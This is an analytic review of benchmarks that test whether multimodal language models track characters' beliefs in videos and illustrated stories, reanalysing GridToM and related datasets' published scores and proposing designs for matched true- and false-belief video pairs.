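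Perceptual access reasoning is the main alternative. Yellow's access in GridToM's first-order stories is uninterrupted. Under this rule, if the door is open, yellow sees the move and will get white's location right, so the answer is "purple". If the door is closed, yellow doesn't see the move and will get the location wrong, so the answer is "red", the only wrong location offered. With a third option, the rule would not be enough to choose an answer, because it doesn't specify which wrong room yellow has in mind. Psychologists still disagree about whether children who pass false-belief tests rely on this rule, and *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* is a recent contribution to the dispute.

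A model would also pass with a cruder rule that doesn't refer to seeing. If the green door is closed at the end, it names the room white entered first, and otherwise it names the room white entered last. In the text that accompanies the videos, the model would check for the statement that yellow "cannot see" outside the room instead of checking the door. A model is unlikely to have learned such a rule by chance, and Li and colleagues gave the models no training on the task. But the dataset is now public, and a developer who trains a later model on GridToM-style examples could teach it this rule.

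Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate the general problem with a robot. Researchers sometimes test whether an animal recognises itself by putting a red mark on its forehead and showing it a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for children. Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching how people reach them. Joint accuracy on matched pairs is a stricter measure than accuracy on one version, but it still measures only the answers.

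Varying how the protagonist comes to hold a true belief can narrow the possibilities further. In one of Kosinski's controls, Sam looks into the bag of popcorn. In another, she never looks inside, but a cousin phones to say that the label is wrong, and she believes the cousin. A rule based only on what Sam sees would give the wrong answer in the phone call version. GridToM has only one route to a true belief, the open door. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, welcome Kosinski's controls but argue that researchers should also test other explanations, such as associative learning, as people who study animals do.

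### What a low joint accuracy leaves open

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Suppose it reasons correctly about yellow's beliefs, but its visual processing registers every door as closed. It will conclude that yellow never sees white leave and answer "red" in both versions. It will score 0% on TB, 100% on FB and 0% jointly, the same as a model that always gives the first-location answer. If it registers every door as open, its scores will match those of a model that always gives the reality answer. So although the strategy table lists the scores each strategy would produce, we can't use it to infer a model's strategy from its scores.

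Hu and colleagues call this being wrong for the wrong reasons. They recommend that researchers list what else a test requires and add control conditions to check whether models can do those things. For these videos, the most important control is a question about the green door, which the test lacks.

A door question needs the same safeguards as the belief question. A model that always answers "open" will be right on half the videos, so researchers should ask about the door in both versions and count a pair only if both answers are right. If a model passes this check but gives the same belief answer twice, the error comes after it has identified the door's state. If it gets the door wrong in either version, its belief answers for that pair are weak evidence about its reasoning.

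The two questions should also go to the model in separate sessions. Kosinski reset his models after every completion so they had no access to their earlier answers. The same precaution makes sense for the videos, because a question about the green door points the model to the one detail the belief question depends on.

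## How do multimodal models score on matched video pairs?

Li and colleagues gave five multimodal language models the 500 first-order test pairs from GridToM. With video and text together, the best model answered both versions correctly in 23.6% of pairs. With video alone, the best score was 7.2%. People scored 99.8% with video and text and 84.6% with video alone.

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-vision-pro, and the smaller DeepSeek-VL2-small, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. All ran at temperature 0 on the same seven frames per video. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL in a third, text-only setting, along with four models that read only text. For comparison, twelve adults aged 23 to 32 each answered 100 samples drawn at random from the test set.

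### First-order scores

Each cell gives true-belief, false-belief and joint accuracy, in per cent. A dash means Li and colleagues did not test the model in that setting.

| | Video with text | Video only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 / 99.9 / 99.8 | 84.6 / 99.8 / 84.6 | 98.0 / 98.1 / 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 / 100 / 6.2 | 69.6 / 30.4 / 5.6 | 14.2 / 100 / 14.2 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 16.8 / 100 / 16.8 | 46.6 / 55.8 / 7.2 | – |
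| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 68.4 / 43.8 / 13.4 | 55.6 / 44.0 / 2.8 | – |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2 / 42.8 / 0.8 | 50.8 / 48.2 / 0.4 | 40.8 / 56.4 / 0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6 / 97.0 / 23.6 | 52.2 / 48.6 / 5.2 | 48.6 / 66.2 / 14.8 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | – | – | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | – | 84.4 / 100 / 84.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | – | – | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | – | – | 77.8 / 47.6 / 25.4 |

Six model results show a false-belief accuracy of exactly 100%, but their joint accuracies range from 0% to 100%. Llama-3.3-70B gave the first-location answer to every story, regardless of what yellow had seen, while Doubao-1.5-Pro answered every story correctly. If Li and colleagues had used only the false-belief version, as many earlier tests did, these two models would have tied for first place.

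### Video alone

On video alone, GPT-4o scored 0.696 on the TB version and 0.304 on the FB version. TB + FB − 1 is therefore 0, which means the model got both answers right in exactly as many pairs as it got both wrong. Its answer changed with the door in 56 pairs, in the right direction in 28 and the wrong direction in 28. In the other 444 pairs it gave the same answer twice, usually the reality answer, which is correct only in the TB version, so the higher TB score is not evidence of partial success.

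The table below shows every model's published percentages converted by the same arithmetic into numbers of pairs out of 500. Some of the pairs with both answers wrong may contain invalid answers.

| | Video with text: both right | Video with text: both wrong | Video only: both right | Video only: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 84 | 0 | 36 | 24 |
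| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 67 | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 4 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 118 | 0 | 26 | 22 |

With video only, the five models answered both videos correctly in 106 of 2,500 pairs and both incorrectly in 97. Doubao-1.5-vision-pro had the most favourable split, 36 to 24, and chance alone would produce one at least that good about 8% of the time. So there is no good evidence that any of these models used the state of the door when given only video. Their joint accuracies are all far below the 25% expected from independent guessing, because they nearly always gave the same answer to both videos in a pair.

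When the text was removed, GPT-4o's TB accuracy rose from 6.2% to 69.6%, but its FB accuracy fell from 100% to 30.4% and its joint accuracy fell slightly. Unless some of its answers were invalid, it named white's final room in 69.6% of both the true-belief and the false-belief videos. Its TB score improved because its most common answer changed. Li and colleagues read some of these figures more favourably, writing that GPT-4o, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL perform better on pure video and suggesting that the spatial information in the frames helps. For GPT-4o, this claim is based on the rise in TB accuracy.

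### What the text adds

Adding the text moved GPT-4o from mostly reality answers to almost entirely first-location answers. It gave the first-location answer to both versions in 469 of the 500 pairs and got both versions right in the other 31. If GPT-4o were equally likely to get both right or both wrong whenever its two answers differed, it would get all 31 pairs right about once in two billion attempts. The text therefore made GPT-4o's answers depend on yellow's access, but only in about one pair in sixteen.

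Doubao-1.5-vision-pro and Qwen2-VL show the same pattern with somewhat more successes. In the true-belief version, they still mostly answered as if yellow had seen nothing, which is a poor result given that the text states what yellow can see.

GPT-4o got 71 pairs right from the text alone but only 31 when it also had the video. With video added, Qwen2-VL improved from 74 to 118, while LLaVA-Next-Video rose only from 0 to 4. These results do not support a general claim that video helps or hurts.

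This comparison leaves out Doubao because its scores come from two different models. Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 100% with text, and Doubao-1.5-vision-pro scored 16.8% with video and text, so the frames may have nothing to do with the gap. Doubao-1.5-Pro's perfect score does show that a language model from early 2025 could solve the first-order stories when they were given in words, with yellow's access stated explicitly. DeepSeek-V3 solved 84.4% of them.

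### The human baseline

When people had only the video, almost all their errors came from giving the first-location answer to both versions, as if yellow had seen nothing through the open door. They got hardly any false-belief videos wrong, and their joint accuracy equaled their true-belief accuracy, 84.6%. This pattern fits Li and colleagues' explanation that participants found the open-door rule implausible.

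Li and colleagues report only the average true-belief accuracy of their twelve participants, so readers can't tell whether the errors came from disagreement with the open-door rule or from lack of attention. If two participants had rejected the rule every time and the other ten had made no mistakes, accuracy would be 83.3%, close to the published figure. Occasional mistakes by all twelve could produce the same average.

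People probably also had an advantage over the models. Measuring joint accuracy requires each participant to answer both versions of a story, and someone who watches dozens of near-identical pairs may well notice that the green door is what varies. People scored slightly lower with text alone, at about 98% on each version, which Li and colleagues attribute to the amount they had to read.

The comparison with the models still holds, because even the lowest human joint accuracy on the first-order videos is more than ten times that of the best model in the same setting.

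### Scene questions

People were 99.9% accurate on the three questions about the agents and the rooms they entered. Doubao-1.5-vision-pro scored 76.0%, GPT-4o 75.9%, Qwen2-VL 69.4% and LLaVA-Next-Video 37.4%.

Someone who knew that there were two agents but guessed everything else would score about 26%, so LLaVA-Next-Video had only a weak grasp of the scene, and we can learn little about its belief reasoning from its belief scores. DeepSeek-VL2-small scored 5.9% because of invalid answers, but it must have given them far less often on the belief questions, because a model with nine invalid answers in ten could not have reached 68.4% on the true-belief version.

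The scores of the better models are harder to interpret. For the question about white, the answer key accepts only the first of the two rooms that white enters, so a model that read the whole video perfectly but named the second room would score 67%. GPT-4o's 75.9% could mean that it answered the other two questions perfectly and this one correctly 28% of the time, or that it got about a quarter of the answers to each question wrong. Separate figures for the three questions would distinguish these cases, but Li and colleagues publish only one overall figure for each model.

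### Second-order scores

In the second-order stories, the question is where white believes that yellow thinks white is. The cells again give TB, FB and joint accuracy.

| | Video with text | Video only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 / 99.8 / 99.8 | 81.0 / 99.8 / 81.0 | 97.6 / 98.0 / 96.3 |
| GPT-4o | 50.0 / 47.3 / 5.3 | 49.2 / 37.8 / 3.4 | 50.0 / 72.3 / 39.9 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 50.0 / 45.2 / 17.1 | 50.6 / 42.0 / 1.1 | – |
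| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 56.9 / 46.8 / 7.0 | 48.9 / 48.4 / 3.7 | – |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 48.7 / 39.8 / 0.2 | 50.1 / 41.2 / 0.3 | 49.3 / 50.1 / 0.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.3 / 37.8 / 15.4 | 49.1 / 40.0 / 2.1 | 61.4 / 52.7 / 16.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | – | – | 75.6 / 71.1 / 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | – | 61.5 / 70.9 / 41.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | – | – | 50.7 / 70.3 / 23.7 |
| Mistral-7B | – | – | 62.9 / 39.9 / 14.5 |

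Li and colleagues describe the multimodal models as close to random guessing, but GPT-4o seems more likely to have given a fixed answer on the true-belief (TB) questions. The door is open in some second-order TB stories and closed in others, so a model that always gives the first-location answer will score 50% if the two kinds are equally common. GPT-4o scored exactly 50.0% both with video and text and with text only, and a model guessing at random would rarely get exactly half of 500 questions right twice.

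On the second-order test, GPT-4o's joint accuracy rises from 5.3% to 39.9% when the frames are removed and only the text remains, a far larger gain than on the first-order test. The best language model on the text stories, Doubao-1.5-Pro, solved every first-order pair but only half the second-order pairs, so Li and colleagues overstate the result when they write that language models "excel" at the second-order stories in text.

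The first-order results are more reliable than the second-order ones. In Li and colleagues' printed examples, the two second-order TB answers are swapped. People's near-perfect scores suggest that the key used for marking was correct. If it had the TB answers swapped too, the pairs a model got right would be those marked as right only on the FB version. GPT-4o's joint accuracy with video and text would then be 42.0% instead of the reported 5.3%, and Doubao-1.5-Pro's with text would be 20.2% instead of 50.9%. Li and colleagues' commentary also mentions a second-order score of 0% that is not in their table.

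### Later models

The models in these tables date from 2024 and early 2025, and there appear to be no published GridToM scores for newer ones. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu and colleagues, from the group that built GridToM, tested later models on first-person footage of everyday activities. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-VL-235B each answered 51.3% of the belief questions correctly, compared with 20.4% for GPT-4o and about 72% for people. The footage had no matched true-belief and false-belief versions, so the clear improvement over GPT-4o cannot be traced to better tracking of what a character has seen.

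Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, built the one other matched set of grid-world scenes, Relay Chain, in which an event happens either inside or outside the protagonist's field of view. They tested four small models with public weights, including the versions of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-Next-Video that Li and colleagues had used. The newest of the four, Gemma-4-E4B, seems to be the only model from 2026 with a published result on such scenes in matched true-belief and false-belief versions. Its scores are easiest to interpret alongside the evidence on what these models represent internally. No large commercial model newer than the two Doubao models, which date from early 2025, appears to have been tested on either set.

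The nearest substitute is an experiment in *POPKI*, which varied what an agent in a scene could see and asked for ratings of how surprising the agent's behaviour was, a different task from choosing between two rooms. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o received the same key frames and instructions as the human participants. Gemini's ratings had no correlation with people's (*r* = −0.04), and GPT-4o's had a weak one (*r* = 0.19) that could easily be chance. The reported significance levels imply only about two dozen items, so a moderate correlation is still possible for either model.

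Models score much higher on illustrated stories. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a set of picture-book tasks for children. On belief stories where the text contained everything needed for the answers, and with the illustrations included, GPT-5.4 scored 96.2%, Claude Opus 4.7 98.1% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 94.3%. People scored 84.4%. GPT-4o also scored 98.1%, although it solved only 6.2% of GridToM's first-order pairs with video and text. Because GPT-4o is already near the ceiling on these stories, they can't show whether newer models would do better than it on GridToM.

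An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. When a character had a false belief, GPT-5 put almost all its probability on the container where the character should look, and its answers followed the same pattern when the story came with images. GPT-4o was inconsistent with images. GPT-5's success is hard to interpret because Llama-3.3-70B also succeeded on false beliefs in GridToM, even though its answers did not depend on the character's access to information.

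The evidence of progress under strict scoring is better for text. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran a benchmark that gives credit only when a model answers every variant of a question correctly. GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, at 12.3. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, and people score 87.5. At least some of this improvement probably carries over to GridToM's text setting, where Doubao-1.5-Pro had already solved all the first-order pairs.

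Later models' scores on video alone are much harder to predict, because the five models tested showed no reliable response to the door, and later ones must find it in the frames before better reasoning can help. Testing a later model would take 1,000 first-order questions with seven frames each, all from a public dataset.

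## Can realistic video control what a character knows?

Li and colleagues chose a bare world of walls and doors for GridToM so that they could say exactly what each agent had seen. Other researchers have asked belief questions about more realistic footage, such as a simulated person searching an apartment, recordings from a head-mounted camera, and short films with actors. None of these researchers appears to have staged the same event twice, once with the protagonist watching and once without.

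### A person searching an apartment

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first test to combine video and text. It uses 134 videos, made in a household simulator, of a person looking for everyday objects. The videos average 1,462 frames and 36 actions, and each comes with a text that lists what the rooms and containers hold and what the person does. The test has 600 two-option questions, half about the person's goal and half about what the person believes. There are three types of belief question, with 100 of each.

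- **True belief.** Elizabeth is about to open a fridge that contains wine. If she has been trying to get wine, does she think there is some in the fridge? The right answer is that she does.
- **False belief.** Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that contains no cupcake. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one in the cabinet? The right answer is again that she does.
- **Belief tracked over time.** Charles walks past the fridge without opening it, searches elsewhere, finds no salmon and still doesn't go back. If he has been trying to get salmon, the right answer is that he thinks there is none in the fridge.

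Nobody secretly moves an object in these stories. Jennifer's false belief is a wrong guess about a cabinet she hasn't looked into, whereas Maxi's is an outdated memory of where he put his chocolate. Elizabeth hasn't looked into the fridge either, so neither woman has seen the item she wants. Their stories differ in what the container holds.

This changes what comparing true and false beliefs can rule out. A model that gives the same answer to both halves of a GridToM pair must get one wrong. In MMToM-QA, "thinks it is inside" is right for both true and false beliefs, so a model can pass both by always choosing it. That strategy can be detected only with the tracked beliefs. The table shows what some fixed strategies would score, in per cent, next to the published results with video and text.

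| | True belief | False belief | Tracked belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "thinks it is inside" | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always "thinks it is not inside" | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Report what the container really holds | 100 | 0 | varies |
| People | 95.8 | 96.7 | 100 |
| GPT-4V | 94.0 | 13.0 | 59.0 |

LLaVA, a model with public weights, scored 0%, 0% and 100% on video alone after seeing two worked examples, which is exactly the pattern a fixed strategy would produce.

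GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, comes close to just reporting what the container holds. Jin and colleagues conclude that it confuses the person's belief with the true state of the world. GPT-4 did the same with text alone, scoring 97% on true beliefs and 12% on false ones. Its false-belief score rose to 61% when a method called SymbolicToM gave it only the sentences that mentioned the relevant objects. This would be expected if the list of contents had been biasing GPT-4 towards the answer that matched reality.

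When given both video and text on GridToM, GPT-4o made the opposite error, nearly always answering as if the protagonist had seen nothing. The two results come from different models and different tests, so neither error seems common to multimodal language models in general.

### How Jin and colleagues decide what the person believes

The right answer in MMToM-QA depends on the person's action and on the goal that the question assumes. Jin and colleagues use a program they call an ideal observer, which has access to what the simulated person has observed and discards any belief that conflicts with it. The program then simulates what the person would do under each remaining combination of goal and belief, and discards the combinations that don't fit what she did. (The paper's appendix describes discarding the ones that do fit, which is presumably a mistake.) Each question pairs a hypothesis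 the program kept with one it discarded.

BIP-ALM, a method from the same paper, reasons in a similar way and puts numbers on it. In one example, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that holds two cupcakes and a plate, and the question assumes that she wants a water glass. BIP-ALM uses a language model to estimate how likely her action would be under each belief:

P(opens microwave | wants glass, thinks it is inside) ÷ P(opens microwave | wants glass, thinks it is not inside) = 1.82.

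By this estimate, the right answer is less than twice as likely as the wrong one. Someone with no opinion about the microwave might also open it to check. Jin and colleagues accept that neither option is certain and ask only which is more likely. In BIP-ALM, a belief is a list of places where the object might be, and "thinks it is not inside" means that the list omits one place. "Thinks it is inside" therefore means little more than "has not ruled it out", which is a much weaker belief than Maxi's.

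### Did she see the plate?

Li and colleagues objected that the household video in MMToM-QA cannot by itself show whether the protagonist saw the plate.

People did find the video hard to use by itself. Without the text, their accuracy fell from about 96% to 69.1% on true beliefs and 64.3% on false ones, while removing the video made almost no difference to either. But this drop only weakly supports the objection, because answering these questions mainly requires recognising which container the person is about to open, which the text describes explicitly. On tracked beliefs, people did slightly better with video alone (86.4%) than with text alone (81.3%), probably because they could see someone walk past a fridge.

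The objection applies more strongly to the goal questions. In one of them, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table without picking it up, and the viewer is supposed to conclude that she is looking for a cupcake instead. That conclusion doesn't follow if she never noticed the glass.

The earlier MMToM-QA paper partly answers this objection. Its simulated person observes every object in the same room that is not inside a closed container, so Jin and colleagues know what she saw as exactly as Li and colleagues know what a GridToM agent saw. Jin and colleagues concede that the camera's limited view and objects in the way hide things from the viewer, and they include the text partly for this reason. The objection holds for someone who has only the video, as Li and colleagues state it, but it doesn't show that the designers lost control of what the character saw.

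But under the rule Jin and colleagues used, someone who walks into a kitchen immediately perceives the whole room, including whatever is behind her. This is odd, and arguably odder than GridToM's rule about open doors. Li and colleagues at least explained to their participants that closed doors block perception, while the published instructions for Jin and colleagues' participants include no rule about what a character can see.

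### Two people and an assumed motive

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) contains 225 interactions between two simulated people and 900 questions about them, 300 of which are about belief. It splits the information between video and text, so a model needs both. Sometimes the text gives a conversation and the video shows what happens around it, and sometimes the text narrates one half of the event and the video shows the other.

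In one story, John asks Mary where the beer is. She says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. The question is where Mary is *least* likely to believe the beer was, given that she has been trying to hinder John. The answer is the coffee table, because she must have meant to mislead him and been wrong about where the beer was. If she had been trying to help, the same footage would imply that she believed it was there.

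This is close to a matched pair, but it varies Mary's motive, and answering doesn't require working out what she saw. Shi and colleagues report that most models could solve the belief questions when the assumed motive was helping but consistently struggled when it was hindering. A failure may therefore reflect trouble with deceit, or with the word "least", as much as with false belief. Overall, people answered 98.9% of the belief questions correctly, compared with 93.6% for the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6, 78.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 67.9% for GPT-4o.

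MuMA-ToM also suggests how hard realistic footage is to interpret. Objects are often too small to make out, or the person's body hides them as she picks them up. When Shi and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the characters' actions from the video, 54.4% were correct. Filling the gaps with clues from the text raised this to 86.6%. A model that cannot tell which object someone has picked up is unlikely to work out what another person believes about it.

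### Through the protagonist's own camera

First-person video seems to avoid the problem of access, because the camera points roughly where the protagonist is facing. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) uses videos from Ego4D, a large collection of everyday recordings from wearable cameras. It includes 334 belief questions with four options each, alongside others on goals and next actions.

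EgoToM uses video from a camera on the protagonist's head, so the viewer sees roughly what the protagonist sees. A classic false-belief test requires the viewer to see something the protagonist misses, which such a camera can rarely show. EgoToM has no omniscient view, and nobody manipulated what the camera wearers knew. Most of its belief questions are about the state of an object or the progress of a task, such as whether a lawn mower has enough oil.

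The wearers never said what they believed. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a written narration of the whole clip, including what happened after the chosen moment, and asked it for the belief that had led to the wearer's next actions. In their sample response, someone sewing picks up scissors, and the belief given is that the thread is too thick for the needle's eye. She might equally have thought that the thread was too long or that its end had frayed. GPT-4-Turbo also invented plausible wrong options, using the narration only up to the chosen moment. The researchers screened the questions by hand and dropped those in which a wrong option was partly right.

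Liu and colleagues report that people answered belief questions with 72% accuracy when they saw the last 30 seconds before the question and 71% when they saw only the last five. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 46.7%, GPT-4-Turbo 45%, Qwen2.5-VL 35.6% (42.0% after they adjusted its internal activations) and GPT-4o 20.4%. The best of these model scores is about 25 points below human accuracy.

GPT-4o scored below the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because of how the researchers filtered the questions. They removed questions that GPT-4-Turbo or a large Llama model could reliably answer without video. The wording of the remaining questions tends to mislead such models, so a related model that relied on it could do worse than chance.

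### What a human score of 72% implies

Suppose that people either know the labelled answer or guess evenly among the four options. If they know it in a share *k* of cases, then

0.25 + 0.75*k* = 0.72, so *k* ≈ 0.63.

On this rough model, people could identify the labelled belief in only about five in every eight questions. Either people judge beliefs poorly or the footage often doesn't determine the answer.

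Li, Veerabadran and colleagues lean partly towards the view that people are imperfect observers, citing a human score of 70% on belief questions in a text test where guessing would give 50%. But people seem to answer belief questions well when the evidence determines the answer. They scored above 95% on those in MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, and above 99% on GridToM with video and text.

I expect weak labels account for a good part of the 28% that people missed, because the label depends on what the wearer did next, which the viewer hasn't seen. Giving people six times as much footage made almost no difference, so a lack of earlier context probably didn't hold them back. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that a wearer can reasonably hold several beliefs at once, and that sorting them into true and false is sometimes too rigid.

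The figure is also imprecise. It comes from four colleagues who watched the videos at 1.5 times normal speed and answered 225 questions across the three topics. If roughly a third of these questions were about belief, chance alone could move the score by about ten points either way.

A model's score of 85% on EgoToM would therefore be hard to interpret. The model might understand people better than the four colleagues did, or it might be better at predicting what GPT-4-Turbo would write. Publishing how many people chose each option would help, because a label is suspect if most people agree on a different answer. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues similarly propose comparing a model's choices with the distribution of human choices as well as with the label.

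### Films and picture stories

*MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) came closest to real social life. Sixteen annotators wrote 2,335 questions about 168 short films with human actors, covering emotions, sarcasm, intentions and desires as well as belief. Some questions are directly about perceptual access, such as why a woman didn't protect herself from a man. The answer is that he came up behind her and she didn't see him. A director can make this clear to an audience, but there is no matching version of the scene in which she turns round in time to see him.

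The belief questions are broader too. In one, a woman thinks that the man watching television is aggressive. This is an opinion about his character, with no obvious counterpart to Maxi's two cupboards. On a sample of 100 questions of all kinds, people averaged 86.3%. The best model, LLaVA-Video-72B, scored 67.7% with the frames and a transcript of the dialogue, and 62.1% with the transcript alone. The dialogue evidently contains much of the films' information about the characters' minds.

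CoMMET, from Chen and colleagues, is equally broad but uses illustrated stories instead of video. Its 591 stories cover seven kinds of mental state and moral judgement. In one of the picture-book tasks it builds on, a child asks her father for the big cookie, but he can see only the small and medium ones from where he is standing. He should pack the medium one, yet most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the largest. On perception stories that require the picture, Claude Opus 4.7 got 60.9% entirely right and GPT-5.4 got 53.6%, compared with 68.8% for people. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on illustrated perception stories when the text contained all the necessary information.

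Chen and colleagues generated the pictures with a Gemini model and had to revise about 567 of the 844. In one faulty picture, a toy that should be out of sight lies uncovered in front of the child. An error like that turns a false belief into a true one, but the answer key stays the same.

### What a realistic matched pair would need

The table sets these tests beside GridToM. The human scores are for belief questions, except for MoMentS, where the figure covers all topics.

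| | What fixes the right answer | Matched pairs that vary access? | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridToM, video with text | whether a door was open | yes | 99.8% (joint, first-order) |
| MMToM-QA, video with text | an action and an assumed goal | no | 97.5% |
| MuMA-ToM | words, actions and an assumed motive | no | 98.9% |
| EgoToM | GPT-4-Turbo's account of later actions | no | 72% |
| MoMentS | annotators' judgement | none described | 86.3% |
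| CoMMET, text complete | the written story | none described | 84.4% |

Researchers who want to control what a character perceives have so far had to stipulate what counts as seeing, and people don't always find the stipulation natural. Characters in real footage see as people do, but there is no record of what they noticed. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, names household settings and synthetic video as the main limitation of multimodal tests and recommends real-world video. That would cover a wider range of situations, but on its own it would make it harder to establish what a character perceived.

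A realistic pair of videos could begin like Maxi's story, with the protagonist seeing the object in its first location, so that if she misses the move she has an outdated belief rather than a guess. Someone then moves the object while she watches in one version and while something blocks her view in the other. The question should assume nothing about her goal, and no text should state what she can see.

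Everything else in the two videos should be the same. Actors would struggle to repeat their gestures exactly, and a model might pick up on the difference. A simulator can render the same movements twice. The camera has to show both the move and the protagonist's head. Researchers could then ask people whether she saw the move, and drop the pairs on which they disagree. The obstacle should also vary, from a closed door to a turned back or a raised newspaper. A few of the closed doors should be glass, to detect models that treat every closed door as blocking the view.

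No 2026 dataset is known to include such pairs. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) controls the gaze and movements of two embodied agents, but it measures how models act in cooperative and competitive situations. *MuSeToM* (2026) uses cues from six senses to test whether a model can tell when another agent should revise a belief, but it presents the cues as text.

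Adapting the simulator behind MMToM-QA may be the easiest way to build the pairs. It already records the person's posture and the objects' locations, so a programmer could use these to calculate what is in her line of sight, instead of treating the whole room as visible to her. People sometimes overlook things in plain view, so the designers would still need to ask human viewers what she saw.

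## Do wrong answers come from misreading the scene or from misjudging the belief?

To answer a GridToM question correctly from the video alone, by reasoning and not by luck, a model has to get four things right.

1. **Events:** which rooms the two agents entered, and whether the green door stayed open.
2. **Access:** whether yellow could see white's move.
3. **Belief:** which room yellow therefore thinks white is in.
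4. **Question:** what the researcher is asking.

A mistake at any of these steps can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose the door is open and a model wrongly answers "red". It may have mistaken the door for closed, assumed that yellow was facing the other way, failed to connect seeing with knowing, or taken "should be in" to mean "ought to be in". Only the third is clearly a failure to reason about belief. Even a model that got each step right 90% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 66% of the time. A model's answer depends on all four steps, even if it doesn't work through them in this order.

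### Reading the scene

Even in GridToM's bare world, the best model got about a quarter of the scene questions wrong, and richer footage is harder. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (Zhou and Kong, 2026) splits its second-order task between two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the other agent's position and orientation from the video, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash inferred that agent's belief from the description. Gemini got the orientation right in 59.7% of cases from video alone and in 50.9% when it also had the sound. The best version of the whole system answered 50.7% of the belief questions correctly. Because so many of the orientations were wrong, this score is a poor measure of how well the second model infers beliefs.

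Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, had similar trouble with pictures of a person seen from above. In pilot runs, models could not reliably tell which way the person was facing, so they drew an arrow along the person's line of sight. Even with the arrow, GPT-4o correctly judged whether the person could see a number or letter on the floor only 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the angle, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 81% to 99%.

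### Working out what the protagonist saw

Majumdar and colleagues' Relay Chain scenes test the second step directly. Two agents hold gates open with levers so that a third can walk through, and the model must say whether the protagonist saw this happen, which the paper calls a belief question. The event is within five squares of the protagonist in the true-belief layout and farther away in the false-belief layout. The four models scored 79% to 100% on the true-belief layout but only 2% to 31% on the false-belief one. Whenever the event had happened, they mostly said that the protagonist had seen it, regardless of distance.

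A further set of scenes, in which the event never happens, helps to show whether the models misread the scene or misjudge the belief. With one of the lever-holders as protagonist, Gemma-4 correctly answered "no" every time in these scenes. It could therefore tell whether the event had occurred, and its mistake was to ignore what the protagonist could see. Majumdar and colleagues attribute this pattern to all four models, but LLaVA-NeXT doesn't show it. With one lever-holder, it was right in only 10% of the scenes where nothing happened within view, so it was mostly answering "yes" regardless of the scene.

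The wording of the question also matters. When asked whether the same lever-holder *knew* if the event had occurred, Gemma-4 was right in both layouts every time the event took place. These answers suggest that the model can work out what the lever-holder has access to, contrary to its answers to the other question. But when the event did not happen and the lever-holder had a clear view, Gemma-4 was right only 59% of the time. It may have taken "know whether it happened" to mean "know that it happened". The five-square limit is also arbitrary, and a model that has not been told about it could reasonably assume that the protagonist sees farther.

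### From perception to belief

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) separated the second step from the third in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, using written stories from two existing tests. ToMi has short stories about moved objects, and FANToM has conversations that people leave and rejoin. For every sentence, they recorded which characters had perceived it. They then gave eight language models two tasks. In the first, the model listed who perceived each sentence. In the second, it received the correct list and answered the original belief question.

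The models did well on the first task, with an average accuracy of 78% on ToMi and 93% on FANToM. Having the correct list helped much less than one might expect. On ToMi, averaging the published scores over the eight models gives:

| | Story only | Story with the list of who perceived what |
|---|---|---|
| True-belief questions | 71% | 83% |
| False-belief questions | 50% | 52% |

The false-belief average combines large gains and large losses. Claude 3 Haiku rose from 29% to 72%, while Llama-3 70B fell from 80% to 32%. A correct hint shouldn't make a model so much worse, but the list came in JSON, a data format used by programmers, and the format itself may have confused some models. Giving them the story in the same format without the names would have tested this. On FANToM, where a model had to answer five kinds of question correctly to score, no model reached 5% on false beliefs with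 or without the list.

Jung and colleagues then deleted every sentence describing something the character had not perceived. The five models they tested this way now scored 97% to 99% on ToMi's false-belief questions. The researchers conclude that the models had weak inhibitory control, meaning they could not suppress information the character lacked. That may be right, but the deletion also removes the need to infer a belief. In a first-order story, the text no longer mentions the object's new location, so a model can succeed by reporting the only location it has read about. Four of the five models also did worse on true-belief questions than they had with the full list.

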